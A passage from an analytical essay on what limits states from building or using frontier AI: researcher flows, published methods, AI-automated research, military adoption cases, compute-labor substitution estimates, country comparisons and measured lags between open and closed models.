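But only ten of those 31 had purely Chinese careers, a smaller share than among all the authors. The 80 authors with American experience were also the most cited group. Foreign training therefore probably still mattered for the people at the center of DeepSeek's work. However, citations are a rough measure of skill, and a few famous papers can raise an average a lot.

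Johnston and Zegart also found that 70.3 percent of the authors who had moved between countries ended up in China. This and the finding that 87 out of 100 stayed in the United States can both be true, because the two studies started with different people. Sheehan and Zhuang began with researchers at American organizations, while Johnston and Zegart began with people who wrote papers for a Chinese company, so they were bound to find many who had returned. Neither number is a good estimate of how many Chinese researchers go home.

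A shortage of talented researchers is unlikely to be the bottleneck for China, but most governments could not assemble a team like DeepSeek's from their own universities.

### Hiring and publication

A state that can't train enough experts can try to hire them. Companies can forbid departing researchers to take files or reveal specific secrets, but *Mutually Assured Deregulation* points out that trade secret law doesn't cover an employee's general knowledge and skill. A researcher who remembers that a method failed at large scale can avoid it in the next job, and the former employer will probably never find out. Yao Shunyu's move from OpenAI to Tencent is one example of this route for know-how. *We Trained China's AI Researchers*, an opinion article in the Stanford Review, describes an older one, in which many researchers trained at American universities or Microsoft's research laboratory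 in China before joining Chinese companies.

Hiring a few experts may not be enough. *AI Spillover is Different* (2025) argues that much knowledge about AI depends on the setting where people learned it, so even skilled workers may struggle to apply it at a new firm. The paper is about businesses in general, but Britain had the same trouble with its Los Alamos veterans. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025) explains that experts' time is also a bottleneck, because beginners learn tacit skills by working alongside them. A country could hire ten excellent researchers and still wait years for them to train a hundred more.

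Publication spreads knowledge faster than hiring does. OpenAI kept most details of its first reasoning model, o1, secret when it released a preview in September 2024. Four months later, DeepSeek released R1 with a paper describing how it had used reinforcement learning to teach the model to reason. Other developers could then use the method without hiring anyone from either company.

Chan told Congress that American companies had become less willing to share their best research, but Chinese companies still publish detailed technical reports. The nonprofit that makes OLMo also releases its data and training code. Readers still have to get the methods to work on their own chips and data, and by then the leading developers may have found better ones. Keeping any one method secret is therefore a weak limit, but experience with the whole process of developing a model is harder to publish.

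### When AI does the research

AI models now write most of the code at the leading laboratories and do a growing share of the research. This could greatly reduce the number of experts a state needs. Suppose developing a model takes 1,000 person-years of skilled work, 800 of programming and 200 of judging what to try and what the results mean. A team of 200 would need five years. The team would need one year if AI did all the programming, or three if a weaker AI did half of it. A team with nobody able to make the judgments wouldn't finish in any of these cases.

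States don't need the best models to get much of this help, since open models like K3 are already close to them in programming. But the leading developers can use their strongest models internally before anyone else can, and they have more chips for automated research. Automation therefore lowers the barrier everywhere, but it probably helps the leaders first and most. A state can wait for the tools to improve only if it wants to reach a fixed level of capability rather than keep up with the frontier.

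It is less clear whether AI can take over the judgment. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) argues that models already learn some tacit knowledge in pre-training, including things they can't put into words. It predicts that gaps in this knowledge will limit their performance on frontier tasks unless developers find better ways to teach it. Automation could make human expertise scarcer, because beginners learn partly by doing the routine work that models now do.

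If models do learn this judgment, it will become much easier to copy. A laboratory could train a model on its own code, experiment records and internal discussions, so that the model learned some of what only the staff know today. Anyone who stole the model's weights would then get, without hiring researchers, part of the know-how for building the next model.

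## The case that putting AI to use is the limit

The last of the four possible limits is integration. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks countries differ more in how well they use technology than in how much they invent. Applied to AI, this means good models will reach most governments that want them, but only a few will gain much power from them.

### Ding's theory of general-purpose technologies

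Ding's argument comes from economic history. A general-purpose technology, such as the steam engine, electricity or the computer, keeps improving for a long time and has uses in almost every industry. Its full benefits come only when people change other things to suit it. Factories gained little from electricity while one central engine still drove every machine through shafts and belts. The large gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory. In the ChinaTalk interview *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*, Ding says such technologies have often taken four or five decades to spread through society.

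Ordinary engineers matter more than famous inventors in Ding's account. Ding credits Britain's industrial lead more to its many mechanics and machinists, who could install iron machinery in all kinds of businesses, than to James Watt. The Soviet Union had plenty of scientists and spent heavily on research, but its planned economy was bad at spreading computers. Japan won much of the market for consumer electronics in the 1980s but trained too few software engineers, and in the early 2000s it had about half as many computers per person as the United States.

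For AI, the equivalent of machinists would be engineers who couldn't train a frontier model but can adapt an existing one to a hospital's records or an army's supply system. A country needs far more of these engineers than it needs people who know how to build frontier models, who number only a few thousand.

*Engines of power*, by Ding and Allan Dafoe of DeepMind, extends the theory to armed forces by studying how they adopted electricity. Electricity gave militaries searchlights, telephones, radio, better control of guns, and factories that could produce more weapons, rather than the death rays that writers in the 1890s had expected. Change was slow even when the equipment existed. The US Navy could have started using radio in 1899 but took 15 years to adopt it fully, because senior officers thought it threatened their authority aboard ship. Armies also struggled to keep electricians. Before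 the First World War, a US Army electrician-sergeant earned about $40 a month, while a civilian with similar skills earned about $100.

Ding and Dafoe then compare Britain with Russia. The Russian military had paid for electrical research, trained scientists and subsidized companies, and its electric mines were good enough that Japan sent a delegation to study them. But Russia had no leading electrical companies, and the war cut off imports of key parts. One of the two main Russian armies at the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914 had only 25 telephones. The Germans learned its marching orders from poorly protected messages, and Russia lost the battle badly.

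Russia was a poor country, so its failure might have had little to do with electricity. To check, Ding and Dafoe look at submarines, which appeared around the same time but had few uses outside war. Russia did much better with them. Its Bars-class submarines sank eight merchant ships in the Baltic in 1916 and 1917, compared with 15 sunk by British submarines there. Ding and Dafoe conclude that a small group of experts can master a single weapon, while a general-purpose technology needs a broad civilian industry.

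The comparison helps, but it doesn't fully rule out poverty as the explanation. Even a poor country can find skilled crews for 18 submarines, but finding enough educated people to run communications for an army of millions is much harder. Ding and Dafoe also acknowledge that electricity is a single case.

They use it to argue against Horowitz, who thought commercial AI might narrow the gaps between militaries. They also thought forecasts of a military transformation within ten to twenty years were much too short. For radio, they date the British fleet's first sets to 1900, the first use in war to 1904 and widespread use in the Royal Navy to 1914. Large language models have moved faster so far. The US military was using one to help choose targets less than four years after ChatGPT came out. But first use is easier than reorganizing around these models, which no military has clearly done yet.

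### What integration requires of a military

*Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler 2026) is the most detailed recent study of these obstacles. Jake Steckler, a former US Army aviation officer at GovAI, an AI policy research organization, draws on personal experience and on interviews with people in the US military, the defense industry, universities and Ukraine. The study groups the obstacles into eight kinds: technical problems, culture, bureaucracy, politics, industry, testing, integration into units, and human oversight. The interviews are few and the study doesn't measure how much delay each obstacle causes, so it is better evidence of how adoption fails than of how often it fails.

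A military first needs data that a model can use. The manager of a US Army AI project said in 2024 that the Army's data was "spread out all over the place" and unlabeled. Much of the data is also on networks with no internet connection, so the model has to run on those networks.

Buying the technology is slow too. In 2023 the Pentagon started a program called Replicator to field thousands of autonomous drones within two years, but by the deadline it had delivered only hundreds. The program had to use the military services' existing contracts, and officers who may have lacked technical expertise chose the drones. Most were Switchblades, which cost about $100,000 each and had performed badly in Ukraine.

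Testing can take longer than building. The Navy ordered the Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, in 2012. It flew a year later, but the Navy didn't clear it for operations until 2019. The Navy decided to retire the aircraft in 2024. Skipping tests can also cause problems, as when the Switchblade's early tests didn't prepare it for Russian jamming.

Units then need trained people and instructions for using what they receive. Ukrainian soldiers told one interviewer that a drone pilot takes about three months to become minimally effective, while the US Army's new course lasts three weeks. Replicator gave units drones but no new doctrine for fighting with them. Officers also change jobs often. *Honchoing AI in the Air Force*, from Georgetown University's research center CSET, recommends a senior AI leader who stays for six to ten years.

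Finally, commanders have to trust the system. During fighting with Yemen's Houthis in 2024, the captain of an American warship put off installing an AI software update because of uncertainty about using it in combat.

### Helicopters, drones and Maven

Steckler's main case is the Army's attempt to pair Apache helicopters with drones. In Iraq in 2006, a task force called ODIN combined the two and kept changing its equipment and methods. Its commander said missions succeeded up to 95 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent when the aircraft worked alone.

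Instead of building on this success, the Army began assigning an aging drone called the Shadow to its helicopter units in 2014, mainly to provide pilots with extra surveillance. The Shadow took a long time to launch and couldn't fly in weather that an Apache could handle. Already busy pilots had to deal with its technical problems. Some units left their Shadows at home when they deployed. But the Army rewarded officers for persistence and gave them few ways to report failure, so the program continued until 2025. Steckler's own squadron won an award in 2021 partly for its commitment to the program.

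The Army had the aircraft, the money, and evidence from combat that the idea could work. But it was unwilling to reconsider what helicopter units were for, much as the Royal Navy had once treated aircraft as spotters for its battleships.

Maven, the military's AI system for analyzing images, is a very different case. An official at the agency that runs part of it said that image recognition raised its capacity from under 100 targets a day to 1,000, and that adding Claude raised it to 5,000. American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war with Iran, or about 340 a day. If the official's figures are right, target processing was probably no longer the bottleneck. Steckler notes that the faster strikes haven't brought strategic success.

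Adding Claude was relatively easy because the military had been developing Maven since 2017. Maven already had data connections and trained users, and a better model sped up their work. A state that obtained the same model without such a system would have had to build one first.

### China's purchases of DeepSeek and Qwen

China's military can use good models from Chinese companies, many of them free. Public purchasing records are the best evidence of what it wants to do with them. Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* found dozens of purchasing documents from a six-month period for tools based on DeepSeek's models. These are a tiny share of the military's purchases, since the website that posted them publishes around 25,000 notices a day. A Reuters investigation published in the Taipei Times (2025) found a dozen tenders that indicated the use of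 DeepSeek and one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen.

The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China published more recent records in November. According to IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026), a news report on their findings, China's military asked in January for servers for a command system that could run Qwen and DeepSeek. In May it described a project to write software and build AI agents on a network with no internet access, using DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax models. In July it asked for DeepSeek at a training facility for cyber operations. The committees didn't identify any live operation in which the military had used DeepSeek.

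A buyer that lists four families of models probably isn't short of models. But these records only show what the military wanted to buy. They wouldn't show whether a Chinese unit received a system and left it unused, as American units did with the Shadow.

Other evidence points to serious interest at an early stage. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents in which researchers trained Chinese systems on the outputs of American models. The security company Recorded Future (2025) thinks the Chinese military is likely prioritizing specialized models over general ones for intelligence work. Fitting models to such work is a form of integration.

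Ding's theory implies that the Chinese military should do best if it can draw on civilian AI companies. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* examined 2,857 AI-related contracts from 2023 and 2024. State-owned companies and research institutions with long-standing military ties made up eleven of the top fifteen winners. But about three-quarters of the organizations with at least two contracts came from outside the traditional defense industry, so the military has links to civilian companies.

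It is less clear how well AI is spreading through the rest of China's economy. Ding has argued that China is much better at inventing technology than at spreading it. Luong (2026) disagrees in *Two Loops*, a paper for a US congressional commission, arguing that cheap open models help Chinese industry adopt AI faster. Developers have made more than 100,000 variants of Qwen, but many of those developers are outside China, and making a variant is much easier than changing how a factory works. The Chinese government seems to agree with Ding that spreading technology matters, since Chan describes its "AI Plus" program as an effort to bring AI into manufacturing, health care and government services.

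China's military leaders may find it harder to decide how far to trust AI. Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, used keywords to search more than 145,000 articles in the military's official newspaper. The number insisting that human commanders have the final say over AI rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. Coverage of AI also grew, but more slowly, from 967 articles to 2,513. The newspaper prints official policy, so these counts don't show what officers privately think.

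Xi Jinping has been removing the experienced commanders on whom this policy depends. In January 2026 the government began investigating the last two top generals with substantial operational experience. Lim thinks Xi hopes AI will make up for commanders he doesn't trust. But inexperienced commanders would probably be worse at noticing bad advice from a model. *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield* (Liu, 2026) reports that the newspaper has itself warned about models that change the facts to suit a user's biases.

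### Ukraine's fast adoption

Ukraine has adopted AI in drones faster than much richer countries, even though it has no company that builds frontier models and its military relies partly on Western cloud services. Steckler reports that Ukraine cut the time for testing and approving unmanned systems from one or two years to as little as two weeks. One Ukrainian company sells guidance modules for $300 per drone. According to a study Steckler cites, AI-assisted navigation raises the share of drones that reach their targets from about 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent.

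Drones make this speed possible because they are cheap enough to abandon, unlike a new fighter jet. One soldier told Steckler that if something fails, "we simply stop using it."

Ukraine's success is only partly evidence about frontier AI, because most of these drones use small, specialized models and nearly all still need a human pilot. Ukraine trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025. But Ukrainians have also fielded other software quickly. CSIS's *Six Questions Every DOD AI and Autonomy Program Manager* contrasts Ukrainian volunteers, who can field useful military AI software in weeks, with American defense offices that often struggle to do so.

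### Whether organizational capital predicts the order

Horowitz's three measures of organizational capital allow only a rough comparison of these militaries:

| | United States | China | Ukraine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of the job | Sometimes narrow, as in Army aviation | Hard to judge from official sources | Broad: stop the invasion by any means that work |
| Experiments | Very large research budget, but little tolerance of failure | Rapid prototyping, but no reliable budget figures | Constant, often at the front |
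| Age, counted from the last change of regime or lost major war | About 50 years if Vietnam counts as a lost major war, over 200 if not | 77 years | 35 years since independence |

The entry on Chinese prototyping comes from *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), which is based on thousands of the Chinese military's requests for proposals.

These measures correctly put Ukraine first for drones, but the pressure of war, which the theory leaves out, could explain its lead just as well. Some senior Ukrainian leaders at first dismissed small piloted drones and drones controlled through fiber-optic cables as too primitive. They changed their minds after Russia gained an early advantage and Ukraine risked losing more territory.

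The measures don't clearly rank the United States and China. The American military was the first of the two known to use a frontier language model in a large war. It had access to one of the best models and a system ready for it, and using the model for targeting didn't require much reorganization. Horowitz's theory allows for this, provided that an analyst judges in advance how much change each use requires. China also hasn't fought a major war since 1979, so it may have capable systems that outsiders haven't seen in use.

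### Can AI agents do the integration?

The strongest challenge to Ding's view is that AI can now do some of the work of adopting AI. An agent can read the documentation for an old database, write software that connects it to a model, convert and label the records, and test the result. A government with few engineers could do what used to take a large team. China's request for models that can build software and agents on a closed network suggests that its military also sees this possibility.

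The time saved depends on how much of the delay was technical. If an agent had designed the Fire Scout in a day, the Navy would have saved about one of the seven years between the contract and clearance for use. The savings should be larger for software, which is cheaper to test and needs no factory. But somebody still has to give the agent access to secret data and decide who is responsible for its mistakes. Steckler adds that agents still aren't accurate and consistent enough for high-stakes military decisions. Better agents will reduce that problem, but they won't overcome officers' reluctance to give up jobs or budgets.

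Agents could also let a government avoid parts of its own bureaucracy. If a few officials can build a tool themselves, they may not need a new contract or another department's engineers. An organization that allows this will probably adopt AI much faster than one that requires the usual approvals, even if both use the same agents.

### Ready-made products

Many AI products need hardly any integration. An analyst can use a chatbot to translate or summarize documents on the first day. JBizNews' *Pentagon's AI Push Faces Human Problem As Soldiers Struggle To Keep Pace* reports that the US Army's outgoing chief information officer wanted to give everyone AI tools and "see what happens." He also said getting people to adapt was a bigger obstacle than the technology.

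Companies can put AI to use quickly. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), the delivery company DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models. It estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take six months. That is a substantial delay, but far shorter than the decades in Ding's historical examples. However, DoorDash has modern software and skilled engineers, and it doesn't have to test whether a mistake could kill someone.

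Ready-made products therefore spread the simpler benefits of AI quickly. They help much less when an organization has to change who makes decisions, or when the product needs data that nobody has collected.

### Small units

A small unit can often act without waiting for the rest of the military to change. The US Army's 25th Infantry Division has a 13-person laboratory that builds and tests its own drones. SpektreWorks, an American company with perhaps fifteen employees, won a $30 million contract in 2025 for an attack drone copied from an Iranian design. American forces used the drone in combat less than a year later.

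But a success in one unit may not spread. Task Force ODIN had found a good way to combine helicopters and drones by 2006, but the Army still spent more than a decade on a worse one. Fighting a large war also requires thousands of units to share radio frequencies, airspace and supplies. Steckler expects a major war to quickly remove political and bureaucratic obstacles, but not shortages of parts or the need to train people. Ukraine's experience with F-16 fighters supports this. Its allies agreed to supply them in May 2023, but the first didn't arrive until August 2024, and pilots needed several more months to use them consistently.

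Such delays matter much less to a state that needs only one capable team, such as a group of hackers.

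## Whether one factor can make up for another

Advocates of different limits disagree first about whether a state that is short of one factor can make up for it with more of another. If good researchers can replace missing chips, an embargo on chips achieves little, but if they can't, an embargo is enough to hold a state back and extra researchers won't help much. McGuire, who argues that compute is the main limit, assumes that researchers can't replace chips. Many people concluded from DeepSeek's cheap training run that they can.

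The three invented states that searched networks for security holes couldn't substitute one factor for another at all, since an extra team without chips found nothing. Real research is probably more flexible, and economists have a standard way to describe how flexible it is.

### A formula for substitution

A constant-elasticity production function combines compute K and research labor L into research output Y:

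Y = (0.5K^r + 0.5L^r)^(1/r)

The two 0.5s give the factors equal weight, and r sets how easily one replaces the other. The elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − r), measures how strongly a developer changes its mix of the two factors when their relative price changes. At an elasticity of 2, if compute becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to labor, a developer that minimizes its costs will use about 2 percent more compute per researcher. Economists call two factors substitutes if the elasticity is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

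Suppose the leading state has one unit of each factor, so its output is 1, and a follower has a tenth of the leader's compute. At an elasticity of 0.5, r is −1. If the follower has as much labor as the leader, its output is 1 ÷ (0.5/0.1 + 0.5/1), or 0.18. Increasing its labor tenfold raises this only to 0.20, because the compute term, 0.5/0.1, makes up nearly all of the sum in the brackets. At an elasticity of 2, the same increase in labor raises output from 0.43 to 3.0.

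| Elasticity | Output with 1 unit of labor | Output with 10 units of labor | Labor needed to match the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.20 | No amount is enough |
| 1 | 0.32 | 1.0 | 10 |
| 2 | 0.43 | 3.0 | 2.8 |

Even at an elasticity of 2, a follower with as many researchers as the leader produces less than half as much, and it needs nearly three times as many researchers to catch up. Training that many people takes years, so an embargo can do a lot of damage even where researchers could eventually make up for the missing chips.

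The formula is symmetrical, so the same numbers apply to a rich state that can buy any number of chips but has a tenth of the leader's researchers.

### Estimates for AI research

The most direct estimate comes from Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* They studied how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed their mix of compute and staff between 2014 and 2024, using 27 observations that each covered one company in one year. Over that period, compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies used far more of it per employee. From this, Whitfill and Wu estimated an elasticity of 2.58, which would make compute and researchers strong substitutes.

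They then measured compute by the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its best models. Suppose the cost of a chip-hour halves, but the newest model takes ten times as many chip-hours to train. A full-size experiment then costs five times as much. With this measure, they estimated the elasticity at −0.10. Negative values are impossible in theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

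Both results reflect a decline in the share of the companies' research spending that went to wages. If compute was getting cheaper, the companies were substituting it for researchers' labor. If experiments were getting more expensive, the companies kept paying for them because their researchers needed them.

The data are too weak to show which interpretation is right. Whitfill and Wu knew from a news report how OpenAI had divided its compute in 2024, and they assumed that every company in every year used a third as much compute for research as for training. This assumption fixes the number of full-size experiments, so the data can't show what effect that number has. It also guarantees some of the close statistical fit, because it puts training compute on both sides of the equation. The headcounts included staff who did no research, and many of the wage figures came from job postings and salary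 websites. On the other hand, adding the size of training runs to the equation completely changed the answer, which shouldn't have happened if raw compute were the right measure.

Other researchers have assumed or borrowed a value. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) assumed an elasticity of 1 between compute and scientists. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes Epoch AI, which knew of no good estimate for AI research and pointed to American manufacturing, where the elasticity between labor and capital is about 0.7. At that value, the follower with a tenth of the compute could raise its output from 0.24 to 0.37 with ten times the labor, but no amount of labor could raise it past 0.50.

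Work from 2026 hasn't settled the question. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) calls the evidence mixed and says it is unclear whether experiments need proportionally more compute as the largest training runs grow. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, ask AI companies to publish how they divide their research spending among people, data, experiments and inference, which the companies could work out from their own accounts.

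How far good researchers can make up for missing compute probably depends on what the follower wants. A state trying to match the newest models needs experiments close to their size, and these get more expensive as models grow. A state that wants to reach a fixed level of capability can keep its experiments the same size while chips get cheaper, so its researchers can make up for more of the shortage. This may be why both sides of the debate cite DeepSeek, which got a strong model out of a small final training run but still wants more chips.

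Automating research makes it easier for chips to make up for a shortage of researchers, but not the reverse, because AI researchers run on chips. A state without chips therefore gains little. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses an elasticity of substitution of 0.61 between research tasks. If AI could do half of the tasks, the paper's formula implies that even unlimited chips would raise research output to at most about six times what the human staff could do alone. If AI could do nine-tenths of them, the ceiling would be about 370 times. The model leaves out the chips that experiments need, so these ceilings are too high for a state that is also short of those.

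### Seven countries compared

Countries have very different amounts of money, chips and people, which makes them a rough natural experiment. The table draws mainly on four sources:

- CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an American think tank's index of 185 government-backed projects to build up national AI capabilities;
- Woodward and Rogoyski, for most of the spending;
- Egan (2025), in *Global Compute and National Security*, for China's chip fund and the Emirati chip agreement;
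- Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, for data centers that companies and governments have announced in South Korea and India.

The researcher numbers are Stanford HAI's counts of leading AI authors and inventors. Table entries with a description instead of a number are rough judgments.

| Country | Money | Chips | Researchers | Prominent home-built model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Close to $100 billion in one state chip fund | About 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including rented ones | Very many; 47 percent of top researchers in 2022 had Chinese undergraduate degrees | Kimi K3 |
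| United Arab Emirates | About $148 billion since early 2024, at home and abroad | Up to 500,000 Nvidia chips a year planned | About 3,000 | Falcon |
| Saudi Arabia | Over $100 billion planned | 2,200 megawatts of data centers planned | Few | Arabic-language models from the state company HUMAIN |
| South Korea | Undisclosed for its best-documented national model | Up to 1,536 for that model; 4 gigawatts of data centers announced | Fewer than 6,000 | A.X K1 |
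| France | A share of the EU's €200 billion target | EU sites with about 100,000 chips each planned | Enough to staff a strong developer | Mistral's models |
| United Kingdom | £225 million for its largest public AI computer | 5,448 in that computer | About 34,000 | None near the frontier under British ownership |
| India | About $1.2 billion over five years in the main government program | 5 gigawatts of data centers announced | Many engineers, fewer frontier researchers | Sarvam's models for Indian languages |

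Many of these figures describe plans. CNAS warns that its spending totals mix announced intentions with signed contracts and money already spent. The six countries other than China differ mainly in how far below the frontier they are.

The Emirates and Saudi Arabia have plenty of money but few researchers, and neither has produced a frontier model. This suggests that skilled people are the limit, though the two states may also have lacked chips. The Emirati agreement with Washington dates only from May 2025. Abu Dhabi's government cloud, a finished project with a budget of $3.54 billion, has a little over 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, compared with about 550,000 chips in SpaceX's Colossus 2.

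Gulf governments also can't necessarily use the chips on their territory. AGSI's *The U.S. Data Center Struggle and the Gulf Offer* describes both countries as competing to host computing for American companies. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies own 71 percent of the world's AI compute, wherever it is located. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) therefore counts what a country's companies own separately from what happens on its territory, and notes that neither gives its government control.

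Cheap energy, the Gulf's other advantage, can't make up for much. *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough* (Lokshin 2026) models trade in computing among 85 countries and finds that production costs differ by only 12 to 20 percent, because hardware is most of the cost and has a world price. Foreign customers' worries about regulation, financing or trust can easily outweigh such a small saving.

South Korea and Britain show almost the reverse of what one would expect if researchers were the main limit. Britain has roughly six times as many leading researchers as South Korea, but Stanford HAI credits Britain with fewer notable models. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), which uses a longer list from Epoch AI, counts two language models from Britain in 2025 and nine from South Korea.

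South Korea's A.X K1 shows how little a large model can cost to train. A group led by SK Telecom, a phone company, trained it from scratch in about 73 days on between 1,024 and 1,536 H200 chips. At $2 per chip per hour, the price DeepSeek assumed for V3, the chips would have cost between $3.6 million and $5.4 million, not counting staff, data or experiments. The model has 519 billion weights, with 33 billion active for each token, and anyone can download it, though its size doesn't guarantee that it performs well. A few thousand researchers are evidently enough to build models of this kind, so the limit on going further is more likely to be compute and the money for it. However, South Korea has unusual help from its large electronics and telecommunications companies.

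Britain's problem is more about ownership, since an American company owns Google DeepMind's work in London. Britain is also a close American ally and usually has access to the best American models, so it has had less reason to fund its own.

The French company Mistral began with people who knew how to train large models, because its founders had worked at Google DeepMind and Meta. Its models are the second most common starting point for other governments' national models, after Meta's Llama. France can also buy American chips, so it probably trails the frontier because of how much computing it can pay for. Even the planned EU sites would each have less than a fifth as many chips as Colossus 2. Woodward and Rogoyski also mention that European industry pays about twice as much for electricity as American industry, but Lokshin's result suggests that this explains little of the gap.

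India's government has concentrated on models that work in Indian languages and on using them in health care and education. It hasn't seriously tried to match the frontier, so it is hard to say what would have stopped it. The country has a huge number of software engineers but depends on foreign capital and chips, which suggests that money and compute would have been the limits.

China comes closest to the frontier, but it also has far more chips than the other six and probably more researchers, so comparing it with the Emirates can't show whether chips or researchers made the difference. Comparing it with the United States is more useful, because China has roughly similar talent and about a seventh of the compute. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's chief executive, has said that money was never the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem."

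For a state with a seventh of the leader's compute and equal labor, the formula gives an output of 0.25 at an elasticity of 0.5 and about 0.47 at an elasticity of 2. Chinese models are closer in quality to American ones than one might expect from either number. But the formula measures only the research a state does itself, and a follower can also use what others have published and distill their models. The quality of Chinese models therefore doesn't show how well researchers can replace chips.

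### Buying a finished model instead

The formula also leaves out the cheapest substitute, which is to download an open-weight model. Woodward and Rogoyski give rough costs for what a government without its own frontier developer can do:

| What the government wants | Approximate cost |
|---|---|
| Adapt an open model to a national language or a particular field | Under $10 million per model |
| Test models and train people to operate them | Tens of millions of dollars a year |
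| Run models for government and critical infrastructure on its own chips | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars |
| Buy a cluster of 100,000 chips for training near the frontier | $3 billion to $5 billion |

The cluster would also need 130 to 180 megawatts of power and would lose value quickly as better chips came out.

Most governments choose the cheaper options. Of the 25 national projects whose starting model CNAS could identify, 14 used Llama. By June 2026 there were 21 projects to train below-frontier models from scratch, more than twice as many as at the end of 2024. Both kinds of project still depend on foreign technology. Nvidia supplies the chips for 45 percent of the infrastructure projects in the index, and governments that build their own data centers to avoid American cloud companies usually still use American hardware.

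These choices make it harder to use national programs as evidence. A government without a frontier model may have been unable to build one, or it may have decided that renting or downloading was good enough. The Gillis made the same objection when Horowitz treated every group that hadn't adopted suicide bombing as unable to adopt it. Even large spending doesn't prove that a government is aiming for the frontier. Japan and the Emirates account for nearly two-thirds of the spending that CNAS has found, but Woodward and Rogoyski describe Japan's goal as a fallback for particular needs.

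Governments may have less faith in renting since the United States cut off foreign users in June 2026. The French president warned that European governments couldn't build on models that might disappear overnight. Even before the cutoff, more governments had begun to try on their own. About half of the projects CNAS has added since January 2026 have no disclosed foreign partner. Some may have undisclosed partners, and most will still need Nvidia's chips. But if a country tries hard to build a frontier model and fails, that will be much better evidence of what limits the spread of capabilities than another country's contentment with renting.

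## How far behind followers are, and how fast costs fall

People who study these limits also disagree about whether the limits block a state from getting a capability or only delay it. McGuire predicts that a state short of chips will fall further behind the leaders every year. This is compatible with Heim's prediction that any fixed capability will become easier to obtain.

### Measured lags

Most measurements compare either Chinese models with American ones or open-weight models with closed ones. These comparisons overlap a lot, since nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed. Epoch AI has made most of the measurements. Others come from CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and from independent analysts, including scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

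| Source | Comparison | Period | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese and best American models | 2023 to December 2025 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | Best open and best closed models | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI | Best open and best closed models | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the frontier | April 2026 | About 8 months |
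| scaling01 | Kimi K3 and the American frontier | July 2026 | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| Epoch AI | Open and closed models at understanding photos of furniture assembly | September 2026 | About 7 months |

All figures except the CAISI and furniture ones use Epoch AI's capability index, which combines scores from many tests. The index estimates how hard each test is and how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. It then gives each model the rating that best predicts its test scores. The scale is fixed by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

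Epoch AI measured China's lag on each day as the time since the best American model last scored no higher than the best Chinese model available that day. It treated scores within one point as equal. The longest lag, 14 months, ended in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4.

A lag measured this way grows by a day every day until a follower releases a better model. By the same rule, the scores Epoch AI published in September 2026 put China 7.1 months behind on July 15. Kimi K3 came out the next day and cut the lag to 4.4 months. By September 1 the lag was back up to 5.9 months, because no Chinese developer had released anything better. An estimate made just after a follower's big release will therefore show a much shorter lag than one made just before it.

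### Why the estimates disagree

Between January and May 2026, the best open models scored 8 points lower on average than the best closed ones. The frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, an 8-point gap should mean a lag of about seven months, but Epoch AI reports a lag of only four months for the same period.

Most of the difference comes from how Epoch AI decides that an open model has caught up. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch AI recalculated them many times from random samples of the test results. It counted an open model as level with an older closed one if the open model scored higher in at least 5 percent of these recalculations. An open model can therefore meet the standard even if it is probably worse. When Epoch AI instead required the open model's main score to be higher, the lag rose to six months.

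The remaining month isn't surprising, because the frontier advances in uneven steps and the 8-point average is uncertain. Epoch AI compares 8 points to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. Six or seven months is therefore a better estimate of how far open models trailed in early 2026.

Epoch AI also finds different average lags for Chinese models (seven months) and open models (three months) over almost the same years. One reason is that the best open models used to be American. Meta's Llama 3.1 scored slightly higher than GPT-4o ten weeks after GPT-4o came out, when Chinese models were still clearly worse.

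The choice of tests can matter even more than the matching rule. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, has a competing index, which yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* uses to find the earliest closed model that performed as well as each open one. SemiAnalysis, a research company, averages four tests instead. The results for two DeepSeek models are very different:

| Model | Artificial Analysis index | SemiAnalysis average | Epoch AI index, one-point rule | CAISI tests |
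|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3, December 2024 | 9.8 months | About 7 months | 3.4 months | |
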